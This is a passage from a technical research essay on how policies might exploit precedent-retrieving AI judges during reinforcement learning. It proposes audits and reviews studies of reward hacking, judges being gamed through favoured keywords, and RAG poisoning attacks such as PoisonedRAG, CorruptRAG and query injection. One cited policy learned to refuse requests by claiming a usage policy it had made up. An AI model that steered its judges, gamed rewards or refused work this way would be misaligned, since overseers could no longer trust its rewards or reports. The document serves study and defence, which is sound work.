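The largest relevant test used factual questions. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, rewrote queries from four question-answering datasets to be less formal, less readable or more polite, added typing errors, or translated them into Afrikaans and back. They measured how well two retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, still found passages containing the answer among their top five results. Averaged over all the rewrites, retrieval performance fell by 16.7% for Contriever and 13.3% for ModernBERT Embed. It fell by about 20% with translation into Afrikaans and back, 19% with typing errors and only 6% with more polite wording. On one dataset of real search queries, informal wording reduced performance by 40% for Contriever and 16% for ModernBERT Embed, so sensitivity to wording depends partly on the retriever.

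The right passages mostly fell in the ranking rather than disappearing from it. With typing errors, Contriever's loss was 22% in the top five but only 12% in the top hundred. A judge that reads five precedents would still miss a case that had fallen to twentieth place.

These figures don't measure how often a policy could steer retrieval. The measure ignores swaps between passages that both contain the answer, so the retrieved lists may have changed more than the losses suggest. But the queries were short questions, where a few words make up much of the text, and rewording a response of several paragraphs might shift its embedding less. Cao and colleagues rewrote the queries without regard to what they would retrieve. Training selects for wordings that earn reward, so the average effect of a rewrite can understate what a policy could achieve.

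*Class-RAG* (2024) comes closer to a judge with precedents, because it classifies content using retrieved examples of safe and unsafe text. On the harder of two test sets, eight examples raised its score from 0.377 to 0.839 on unaltered inputs. After the researchers inserted punctuation characters, eight examples raised the score only from 0.227 to 0.354, slightly below the score for unaltered inputs without examples. Simulated typing errors reduced the score with eight examples only to 0.779. The examples helped less when punctuation disguised the text, but these classification scores don't measure how often the retrieved examples changed. On the easier test set, the score with eight examples stayed above 0.94 under every alteration.

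Deliberately steering the query can have a much stronger effect. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appended the same short text, containing a question the attacker chose, to every user's query. They also planted five passages about that question in the database. Although the users had asked about other things, the planted passages made up 99%, 100% and 84% of the five passages retrieved on the three datasets. In a comparison attack that planted general-purpose passages and left the queries alone, the planted passages' share never exceeded 2.4%. The two attacks used different passages, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the query text alone.

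Wang and colleagues also ran the altered queries against a clean database, which is the nearest published parallel to steering towards honest precedents. They counted a reply as diverted if it contained the attacker's false answer or even one significant word from the attacker's question. On the Natural Questions dataset, none of the three models was diverted without retrieval. With retrieval, the rates were 2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 68% for Qwen2-7B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. On another dataset, HotpotQA, retrieval lowered Qwen2-7B's rate from 74% to 41%. These results don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Wang and colleagues scored the replies loosely and didn't score the retrieved passages, and because the added text contained an instruction as well as a question. The results still give reason to doubt that a user's question will always keep the search on topic when someone else writes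 the rest of the query. A policy that only rephrases its advice can shift the search less than an attacker who changes the subject.

Direct evidence on this side is scarce. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers that mainly present attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker begins by planting content in the store. Only five act mainly at the retrieval stage, and two of those tamper with the retriever instead of the query. None of the experiments described here recorded how rewording a response changed the labels of the precedents a judge received, so a builder has to measure that on their own judge.

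### The paraphrase audit

The audit compares each response with paraphrases that give the same advice. It works on moral questions because the people who check the paraphrases only have to agree that both versions recommend the same thing, not on whether the advice is right.

1. Collect responses from the policy, including many that people consider bad. For each, write at least eight paraphrases. Some should vary the style without any aim, and others should borrow vocabulary from lenient cases in the bank. Keep the length constant in one set and let it grow in another.

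2. Have at least two people compare each paraphrase with its original without seeing the retrieved cases or the verdicts. Ask them to list what the user is told to do, to whom, how often, with whose knowledge and with what safeguards. The pair passes if the lists match. Cao and colleagues first discarded rewrites whose similarity to the original was 0.7 or less, then had people check 250 of the rest, and about 95% kept the original answer. The automatic filter isn't enough by itself. A similarity of 0.7 allows a turn of 45 degrees, and a high score can hide a missing "not".

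3. Retrieve precedents for both versions and compute the turnover, 1 − |A ∩ B| / k, where A and B are the two sets of k cases. Retrieve twice for the original as well. Approximate search or a summariser that samples its output can produce turnover with no change in wording. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) used such a baseline for product recommendations, comparing the overlap between paraphrases with the overlap between repeated runs of one prompt.

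4. Record the change in the label mix, which is the share of acceptable labels in B minus the share in A. In the messages example, two of five precedents changed, so turnover was 0.4, and the acceptable share rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

5. Record how often the verdict flips. With a binding vote, counting the labels is enough. With advisory precedents, run the judge repeatedly on both wordings, with their own precedents and with none. Then exchange the precedents, so that the judge sees the old wording with the new cases and the new wording with the old ones.

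Other measures of turnover add little in most audits. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) shows that when both sets have k members, Jaccard similarity (the shared cases divided by all the cases in either set) can be calculated from the overlap O as O / (2 − O). Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list, so it may be worth adding if the first precedent influences the judge most. In the paper's experiments on knowledge graphs, all three measures gave similar results for how much the predictions changed between training runs, but the runs mostly matched on whether the correct answer was in the top ten. Similarly, many of the swaps in a case bank can be between cases with the same label, and these swaps can affect only an advisory judge.

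The runs without precedents are needed because wording can sway a judge directly. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which text wrapped around unchanged content flipped safety judges' verdicts. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, rewriting the queries of one dataset reduced performance by 22.5% with retrieval and by 10.8% without it. Attributing the whole 22.5% loss to retrieval would have overstated retrieval's effect by about a factor of two.

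The following acceptance rates, invented for illustration, show how to separate the two effects.

| Wording | Precedents for the plain wording | Precedents for the safety-check wording | No precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Safety check | 30% | 55% | 45% |

The safety-check wording raises acceptance from 20% to 55% when each version has its own precedents. Without precedents, it still raises acceptance by 10 points because the judge responds to the words themselves. The other 25 points come from retrieval, which is confirmed by the 25-point change in both rows when the precedents are exchanged. If the changes in the two rows had differed, the judge would be giving the same precedents different weight under different wordings, and the auditor should report both figures.

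If half of the paraphrases retrieve lenient cases and half retrieve strict ones, the mean change in the label mix is zero, but a policy can learn to use only the lenient half. The audit should therefore also report how often at least one paraphrase in a group turns a rejection into an acceptance. If each paraphrase did so 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed in 34% of groups of eight. Thirty verdicts on one wording leave an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points either way when the true rate is near one half, so adding responses is usually more useful than repeating verdicts on the same wording. To compute the intervals, the auditor should again resample whole topics, which also keeps all paraphrases of one response together.

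The results apply only to the retriever and precedent bank tested. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), pairs of embedding models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents for the same queries. Changing the embedding model can therefore replace about half of the retrieved precedents even when the wording stays the same, so the audit would have to be repeated after such a change, even for a judge that had passed it.

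### When the precedents ought to change

A retriever could pass the first part of this audit by returning the same five cases for everything, but it would then also ignore real changes in the advice. The audit therefore needs a second set of edits that are small in wording but change the substance, such as adding the teenager's consent or removing a warning. Turnover should be low for the paraphrases and clearly higher for these edits. *Paraphrase Brittleness* similarly separates cosmetic rewording from rewording that adds a constraint. For added constraints, the recommendations had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.133, though much of that change may have been proper because the new requests were for something different.

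Embedding distance cannot replace this judgement of substance. The disguised safety check and the honest offer to tell the teenager first might both lie at 35 degrees, because both mention safety and responsibility. The retriever would then return the same lenient case for both, and only a reader who asks what the parent will actually do could tell them apart.

Some pairs will be hard to judge. In the messages example, the plain version recommended looking through the phone at night, and the other recommended regular checks. A strict annotator could reject that pair because "regular" suggests doing it more than once, so the auditor should rewrite the second version to match before using it. Caveats are harder. A sentence saying that trust matters may lead a parent to hesitate, or it may have no effect. A workable rule is to count a caveat as substance only if it changes what the user is advised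 to do or gives a fact that could change the user's decision. People will still apply this rule differently, so the auditor can report separate results for pairs that every annotator accepted and pairs that only a majority accepted. If steering appears only in the second group, the retriever may be responding to differences in substance that some of the annotators also saw.

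## Predicting whether training will exploit the weakness

Even if the paraphrase audit shows that a rewording would turn a rejection into an acceptance, the policy may not learn that rewording, because training can reward only text that the policy writes.

The policy can learn to exploit the weakness without intending to, as the example of the lone safety check showed. If the judge accepts responses with that phrase more often than the others in their groups, each update makes the phrase slightly more common, so more of the next samples contain it and earn the reward. This growth compounds even though the policy has no information about the case bank. Many weaknesses never matter because the judge's leniency towards a wording has no effect on training if no sample contains it.

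### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this reasoning into a prediction that an auditor can make before training. Their judges checked a policy's answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers. Earlier work had shown that judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin asked which of 14 such patterns training would exploit first.

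The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote the patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third.

They then measured each pattern's propensity and false-positive rate. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of the pattern, estimated from 4,000 samples. The false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the product of the two rates. The exposure figures below are multiplied by the 256 responses in each training step, so they give the expected number of wrongly accepted responses per step.

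In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's responses claimed authority for an answer they didn't give. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, giving the pattern an exposure of 3.33. Another pattern, which cited unnamed theorems as proof, fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of responses, giving it an exposure of 1.35. Training began exploiting the first pattern at step 60.

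The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The researchers recorded their predictions before training for ten further runs. Six used policies seeded with only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The other four repeated earlier runs, but a fixed rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched it.

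| Score computed before training | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) | Patched runs (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each entry is the number of runs in which the score ranked the pattern exploited first highest. In five of the 12 main runs, that pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

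The false-positive rate predicted exploitation almost as well as exposure did. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure was higher for an exploited pattern than for an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for propensity. A judge's high accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary responses is weak evidence that it is safe to train against. One judge, fine-tuned as a verifier from another judge in the study, was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but training exploited it with all three starting policies and exploited the original with only one.

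Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, consistent with a pattern needing a certain number of rewards before it takes over. The first exploited patterns had each collected several hundred rewards by that point. Patching the pattern that had taken over in an earlier run delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place.

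### What one acceptance is worth

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took over, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The two groups also came from somewhat different sources, but the way GRPO calculates advantages is a likely reason that exploitation occurred only on the hard problems.

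Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group and gives them 1, and gives the rest 0. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so an accepted response has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one response in eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.47. (The lone safety check example in the first section gave 2.65 because its standard deviation was calculated by dividing by eight instead of seven.) If q is 0.76, the original policy's accuracy on the easy problems, the advantage is about 0.53. The measured gap between the two advantages was smaller, because the judges also made mistakes and the fine-tuned policies differed from the original. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, and 61% to 67% of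 responses to easy ones, which gives 0.7 to 0.8.

Rejections also matter, because a rejected response has a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern with false-positive rate F has an expected advantage of √(7/8) · (F − q)/√(q(1 − q)), treating q as fixed. This is positive only if F is greater than q, so the judge has to accept the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. In one of the patched runs, for example, the pattern with the highest exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of all responses, and the pattern hardly grew. The pattern ranked third by exposure took over instead.

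For a judge of moral advice, a "hard" prompt is one where the judge rejects most of the policy's responses. The question about the teenager's messages would be hard if nearly every sample recommended reading them secretly and the precedents were against it. If the judge then accepted a single reworded response, that response would receive an advantage near the maximum.

The refund experiments suggest that advisory precedents change verdicts most on close calls. But if the judge accepts about half of a group, an acceptance is worth only 0.94. An acceptance may be worth most on prompts where the judge is too sure of its verdict for precedents to change it. A binding vote has no such trade-off, because the labels decide the verdict even when the judge would have been certain.

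### Applying exposure to steering

Nobody has tested exposure on steering, so this is an extrapolation. Here the pattern is bad advice worded to retrieve lenient precedents, and its false-positive rate is the share of such responses that the judge accepts after reading the retrieved precedents. If 2% of 256 responses per step fit this pattern and the judge accepts 60% of them, exposure is 0.02 × 256 × 0.6, or about 3.1. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over, while exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 runs on hard problems where the top pattern reached that level. Under their timing formula, exploitation would start near step 89, with a 90% window from about step 47 to step 166.

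Training can exploit a pattern even if its starting exposure is below 1.92. In three of the two-pattern runs, a second pattern with a starting exposure of 0.89 to 1.46 replaced the first. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate rose towards that pattern's own, and only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could still gain. Steering could go through similar stages, from a phrase that retrieves one lenient precedent to one that retrieves four. The 1.92 figure also depends on the length of the run, since a less exposed pattern may need more steps. It doesn't carry over to other batch sizes either, because a batch of 1,024 responses would quadruple the exposure but give each response less influence on the update.

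The 60% in the example needs to be compared with the judge's acceptance rate on the rest of the group. If that rate is 20%, the steered wording has an expected advantage of +0.94 each time the policy uses it. At 55%, the advantage falls to +0.09. At 70%, it is −0.20, so training would discourage the wording even though exposure is still 3.1.

The refund experiments suggest more realistic approval rates of 28.7% for plain bad advice and 44.1% for steered bad advice, if correctly labelled near-copies affect both as they affected the refund requests. A steered response in a group of mostly plain ones would then have an expected advantage of about +0.32, and its exposure would be about 2.3 if 2% of responses were steered. Loosely related lenient precedents may have lowered approval in those experiments. If so, training would push the policy away from them. Whether a policy learns to steer an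 advisory judge may therefore depend on how closely the lenient cases in the bank resemble the policy's responses.

Measuring exposure for a given judge takes three steps.

1. Draw 16 responses from the starting policy for each of 250 training prompts, with no instruction to vary the wording. The paraphrases written for the audit can show what the judge would accept, but only the policy's own samples show what it tends to write.
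2. Retrieve precedents for all 4,000 responses, and have people read those that land among lenient cases to find the ones that give bad advice. If 2% land there, that means reading 80 responses. People may disagree about which advice is bad, so compute exposure separately for the responses they all reject and for the disputed ones.
3. Run the judge on the bad responses with their own precedents, and compare its acceptance rate with its average over all samples for the same prompts.

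If a wording is absent from all 4,000 samples, its propensity is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence, so its exposure is at most about 0.19 at a batch size of 256. These bounds apply only to the starting policy. As training makes other habits more common, the policy may begin to write phrases it never wrote before.

The study's results are limited to one small policy trained for 300 steps on problems with integer answers, with judges that were given the correct answer. The 12 main runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies, and the patterns made up about a quarter of those policies' fine-tuning examples. In the two-pattern runs that share was 3% to 3.8%, and exposure still correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first every time. The unseeded policies showed no exploitation, but this may not carry over to steering, because many models will describe monitoring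 as a safety measure without any seeding, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely answers a mathematics problem with a lone brace.

The researchers could also list their patterns in advance and recognise them with simple rules, but a lenient region of a case bank may correspond to hundreds of phrasings, each too rare to stand out. These phrasings retrieve the same precedents, so an auditor should group responses by the precedents they retrieve rather than by their wording.

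### Drift towards the vocabulary a judge favours

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the training experiments closest to steering. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions and answer health questions. One judge scored each response against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Using two judges let the researchers separate the bonus from the quality score.

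The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. It picked up the word preference early, at step 116 for instructions and step 91 for health questions, and on both tasks it ended up worse than a policy trained without the bonus. On a separate test of instruction following, it scored 27.3, compared with 33.3 without the bonus and 31.7 before training. On health questions it scored 44.4, which was better than the 42.8 before training but below the 47.4 without the bonus.

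When exploitation began depended on how often the feature appeared in good responses compared with bad ones. In the three runs where it began earliest (steps 68 to 116), good and bad responses had used the feature about equally often in early training. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces a feature if it accompanies good answers. They attribute the lack of exploitation in the other two runs to the feature being rare, which fits the account based on exposure. If this holds for steering, words such as "safety" and "responsible" would be among the easier ones for a model to learn to use, because good advice contains them too.

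*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar drift in a commercial contract-review system, where one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that a judge scored highest. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords when it assessed the reasons for a decision, and the optimiser began adding a preamble full of them to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding defects did not change. This is one engineer's account of small test suites, and the optimiser changed a prompt instead of a model's weights. But nobody had planted the judge's preference for these keywords, and the optimiser found it from the scores alone.

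Unplanned exploitation also occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent with the benchmark's verifier as the reward. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the verifier's judge model to accept wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped the exploitation.

Whether a learned wording spreads to new prompts may depend on the kind of judging error that led to its reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. If a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it only for that question. But when a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model learned to refuse 98% of new questions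 of that type. Steering resembles the second case, because a cluster of lenient precedents affects every response near it. A policy rewarded for writing "safety check" in answers about teenagers' phones might also use the phrase in answers about tracking a spouse's car, even where the bank holds no lenient case to reward it.

### Whether stronger judges resist

Better judges reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training the same policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and scientific questions. At each checkpoint, three frontier models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

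| Judge used as reward | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In about a fifth of the cases, the judge accepted a response because it was on the right topic, even though it didn't make the required claim. A retriever that ranks cases by overall similarity could make the same error one step earlier, by treating a response about safety as similar to an acceptable case about safety.

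A policy trained against a judge that reasons before scoring can learn an exploit that a stronger judge also rewards, so agreement between judges doesn't prove quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason scored well with their own judge but increasingly badly with GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly with both, but one had learned to refuse the request, claim the request broke a usage policy it had made up, and declare the refusal appropriate. The same exploit worked on GPT-4.1, and the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

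Earlier, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles learned to exploit a judge of its own size under three of four judge prompts. GPT-4o, judging integration problems, was much harder to exploit. They left open whether models get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at noticing. Results from newer models don't settle this either. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" as a correct answer to 84.7% of problems, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns at most 1.5% of the time.

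These judges had a reference answer or written criteria to check against, and most of their errors were misreadings. A steered judge may read everything correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because the retriever gave it a one-sided set of cases. A stronger model might notice that the cases don't fit, but it might also follow precedents more faithfully. GPT-5.6 Luna still showed a large label effect in the refund experiments. The judge's ability makes no difference if the verdict is a simple majority vote of the labels.

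### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a judge that retrieves precedents for each response. There is thus no direct evidence that a policy learns to steer retrieval, and none that it fails to. The nearest studies each lack one part of the loop:

- The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses retrieved documents to check a response for factual errors, so what it retrieves is evidence and not past verdicts.
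- In *LegalEvolver* (2026), a judge picks a scoring rubric from a bank to suit what the policy is doing at that point, but the bank contains no decided cases.
- *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) uses the policy's draft as the search query during training and gives the retrieved examples to the policy, not to the judge.
- *DeepRetrieval* (2025) trains a model to rewrite search queries and rewards it for what they retrieve. A judge with precedents would give that reward only indirectly, through its verdicts.

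An experiment to settle the question would use an advisory judge, a case bank with carefully checked labels, and prompts on which people broadly agree that certain advice is bad. That agreement is needed only for measuring the result. The policy would train under three conditions:

1. The judge reads the precedents retrieved for the response it is scoring.
2. The judge reads the precedents retrieved for another response in the same group, chosen at random.
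3. The judge reads no precedents.

The second condition matters most because the judge sees the same mixture of cases as in the first, but a response can no longer improve its own precedents through its wording. Giving the whole group one shared set of precedents would also remove that advantage, but it would change the mixture of cases. If the policy's language changes equally in the first two conditions, the judge is rewarding the words themselves or the training is causing general drift. If the policy is steering retrieval, then among responses giving the same bad advice, the share of retrieved precedents labeled acceptable should rise in the first condition and stay roughly flat in the second. To confirm steering, the researchers would swap the precedents of early and late responses and check that the verdicts change with them. People who don't know the condition would record what each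 response tells the user to do.

Half of the runs should start from an ordinary policy and half from one seeded with the lenient wording in 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning examples. If even the seeded runs showed no steering, despite exposures well above 1.92 and acceptance above the group's average, the extrapolation from mathematics would be in serious doubt. If only the seeded runs showed steering, the risk would depend on how often ordinary policies use such wording. The researchers should record each run's exposure and predicted starting step before training.

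Repeating each of the three conditions four times with both kinds of starting policy takes 24 runs. The main runs in the study by Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours on a single graphics processor, so training at that scale would take about 115 hours. Longer responses and a larger judge would increase the training time, and the human annotation might cost more than the computing.

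## Estimating the damage from planted or mislabelled cases

A pattern's exposure depends partly on the judge's false-positive rate, and a judge that retrieves precedents can become more lenient without any change to the model. One planted or mislabelled case can lead it to accept advice it used to reject. The damage depends less on the number of bad entries than on which responses the judge retrieves them for.

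### Forms of corruption

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines several ways to tamper with stored examples. Depending on the definition, an attacker may add, remove, relabel or arbitrarily replace up to b examples. The attacker knows which input they want the system to get wrong. These definitions cover examples made of an input and a label, but if a case bank also stores the reason for each verdict, an attacker can alter the reason without changing the facts or the label.

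| Form of corruption | In the messages example | Largest effect on a vote among five |
|---|---|---|
| Added case | A new case of covert monitoring, labelled acceptable, enters the top five | One strict vote leaves and a lenient one replaces it |
| Flipped label | One of the four covert cases now reads "acceptable" | One strict vote becomes lenient |
| Strict case removed or crowded out | Someone deletes a covert case, or adds cases of open monitoring until it drops to sixth place | One strict vote leaves and a lenient one replaces it |
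| Altered explanation | The stored reason now treats the secrecy as unimportant | None, because the vote ignores explanations |

Correctly labelled cases can also crowd out others. A dozen cases of open monitoring, all worded much like the covert ones, could push the covert cases out of the top five, and an auditor who checked every label would not detect the problem.

On moral questions, "mislabelled" needs a meaning that doesn't assume a right answer. A case can be called mislabelled if its stored label differs from the verdict the bank's own procedure produced, as when six of seven annotators chose "unacceptable" and the label reads "acceptable". An auditor can then estimate the damage by comparing the judge's verdicts before and after a change to the bank, without settling the moral question.

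### Scattered and concentrated errors

Yao and colleagues compared the effect of mislabelling cases at random with that of mislabelling the cases most likely to be retrieved. They built a store of 468 cases for six fictional retailers and insurers. DeepSeek decided 34 close calls, and for each one it was shown the three stored cases that a keyword search ranked highest. They then flipped a quarter of the labels and measured how far the decisions moved toward the false labels. When they chose the labels at random, decisions moved by 18.3 points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.4). When they flipped the same number of labels among the most retrievable cases, decisions moved by 40.2 points (30.3 to 50.7). This comparison was not one of their planned tests, but the gap is large.

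The random flips also provide some evidence about the effect of one false label among three, which could not be measured in the experiments with three identical labels. If each label is false with probability 0.25, about 42% of requests have no false label, 42% have one and 16% have two or three. Changing all three labels moved DeepSeek's approval by about 54 points on these policies. If a single false label had no effect, the overall shift should have been at most about 8 points (0.16 × 54), less than half of the measured 18.3. So one false label probably has an effect, although the interval is too wide to be sure.

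Honest mistakes can also be concentrated in one part of the bank. If one annotator misread the instructions and labelled every case about teenagers' phones, all the errors would be in those cases, and a low error rate for the whole bank would hide them.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Most of the evidence on planted texts comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a corpus. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that an attack works if the retriever returns the planted text for the target question and the text leads the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from two parts, one for each condition. They planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages, and the system retrieved five passages at a time. Across 100 questions per dataset, Google's PaLM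 2 gave the false answer 91% to 99% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model.

Texts that met only one condition usually failed. Some baseline texts were almost always retrieved but did not support the false answer, and they succeeded 1% to 6% of the time. Texts optimised only to sway the model were never retrieved and succeeded 1% to 2% of the time. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help retrieval, succeeded 57% to 100% of the time because the retriever often returned them anyway. A mislabelled case resembles these passages, since its facts already place it near similar queries.

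PoisonedRAG became less effective once the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, and clean passages made up more of the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that avoids this limit. It plants one text per question, which presents the correct answer as outdated. Across four GPT models and three datasets, it succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 48% to 83% for PoisonedRAG with one text. Its success rate was similar whether the system retrieved 5 texts or 30.

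Two attacks from 2026 also plant one document per question, each telling a story in which new findings replace the accepted answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91%, but its tests indexed only 115 to 9,139 clean passages, and the paper warns against reading the results as retrieval from a full corpus. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the full corpora, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers, and its attack succeeded on 82%, 82% and 40% of questions in the three datasets. In the same tests, a variant of CorruptRAG succeeded on 49% to 65% and beat the new attack on the third dataset, while PoisonedRAG with one text succeeded on only 14% to 34%. These older attacks scored far lower here than in the 2025 tests, so their success depends heavily on the model and the scoring, and none of the rates in either paper can serve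 as an estimate for a judge.

### What is different about a case bank

Both conditions are easier to meet in a case bank. A bank of moral dilemmas may hold a few hundred cases, with only a handful on any one topic. A planted case about covert monitoring would only have to lie closer to the response than the fifth-nearest case, which might be about something else, rather than outrank thousands of relevant passages. The small corpora in the ToxicRAG tests therefore resemble a case bank more than the millions of passages in the other studies do.

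Unlike a planted passage, a planted case doesn't also have to argue for its answer, because its verdict is already in the field where the judge reads the community's decision. In a binding vote, any case the retriever returns meets the second condition automatically. An advisory judge can still reject the label, but in the refund experiments false approving labels raised approval sharply even without a supporting argument.

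A stored case can also do wider damage than PoisonedRAG's texts, which each targeted one question. It can affect every response that retrieves it, including responses to questions nobody had thought of when the case entered the bank. Xu and colleagues class 31 of 64 attack papers as aiming beyond a fixed set of known queries, compared with only 2 of 56 defence papers. Most published defences therefore address a narrower threat than the threat to a case bank.

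The size of the affected region depends on how the judge uses precedents. In a binding vote, a case counts fully whenever it ranks in the top five, even if it has little in common with the response, so one bad entry in a sparse bank can affect a wide range of advice. With an advisory judge, a bad entry's influence probably fades with distance, since false labels in the refund experiments had much less effect when they came from another request's cases.

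The policy can also cause the judge to retrieve a planted case. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran et al., 2026) describes attacks in which the retriever returns the planted text only if the query contains a trigger, so the system behaves normally on ordinary queries. In those attacks someone has to put the trigger in the query, but a policy training against a judge can learn, from reward alone, the wording that retrieves a bad case.

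### How many bad entries a vote survives

For a binding vote, the worst case has an exact limit. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, studied classifiers that take a majority vote among the k stored examples nearest to an input. Suppose the winning label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b. One added, removed or altered entry can change at most one of the k voters. At worst, a vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The verdict therefore survives any

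⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

corrupted entries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The full theorem adds 1 to the gap if the winning label also wins ties, but this makes no difference with two labels and an odd number of precedents.

In the messages example, the plainly worded advice lost four votes to one. The gap is 3, half of it rounds up to 2, and subtracting 1 leaves 1. One planted case can at most make the vote three to two, so the rejection stands, but two can overturn it. If the vote had been three to two, the formula would give 0, so a single planted case could overturn it. A unanimous vote of five withstands two planted cases, but three can overturn it.

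An auditor usually sees a bank only after any tampering. The bound still applies, because restoring the clean bank takes as many changes as corrupting it did. If the current vote is five to nothing and at most two entries in the whole bank have been added, removed or altered, the clean bank would have given the same verdict.

The bound doesn't grow with the size of the bank. Three bad entries close to a response can overturn a unanimous vote of five whether the bank holds 300 cases or 300,000. Gao and colleagues proved that some learning methods can certify their predictions as long as the number of examples an attacker can corrupt grows more slowly than the total number of examples. That result doesn't help a vote among a fixed number of neighbours, because the attacker only has to control a majority of the cases that vote.

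The guarantee also does not show that the original verdict was fair. If the annotators shared a bias, a large majority will only make an unfair verdict harder to overturn.

### Steering and poisoning together

The guarantee applies to one input at a time. A reworded response is a new input with its own neighbours and gap, so a policy can weaken the guarantee without changing the bank. The table adds an intermediate wording to the messages example, which retrieves one extra lenient precedent. The last column assumes that each label in the retrieved list has a 5% probability of being wrong, independently of the others.

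| Wording of the same advice | Correct labels (unacceptable to acceptable) | Bad entries needed for acceptance | Chance of acceptance with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 1 | Two | 1.3% |
| Partly reworded | 3 to 2 | One | 13% |
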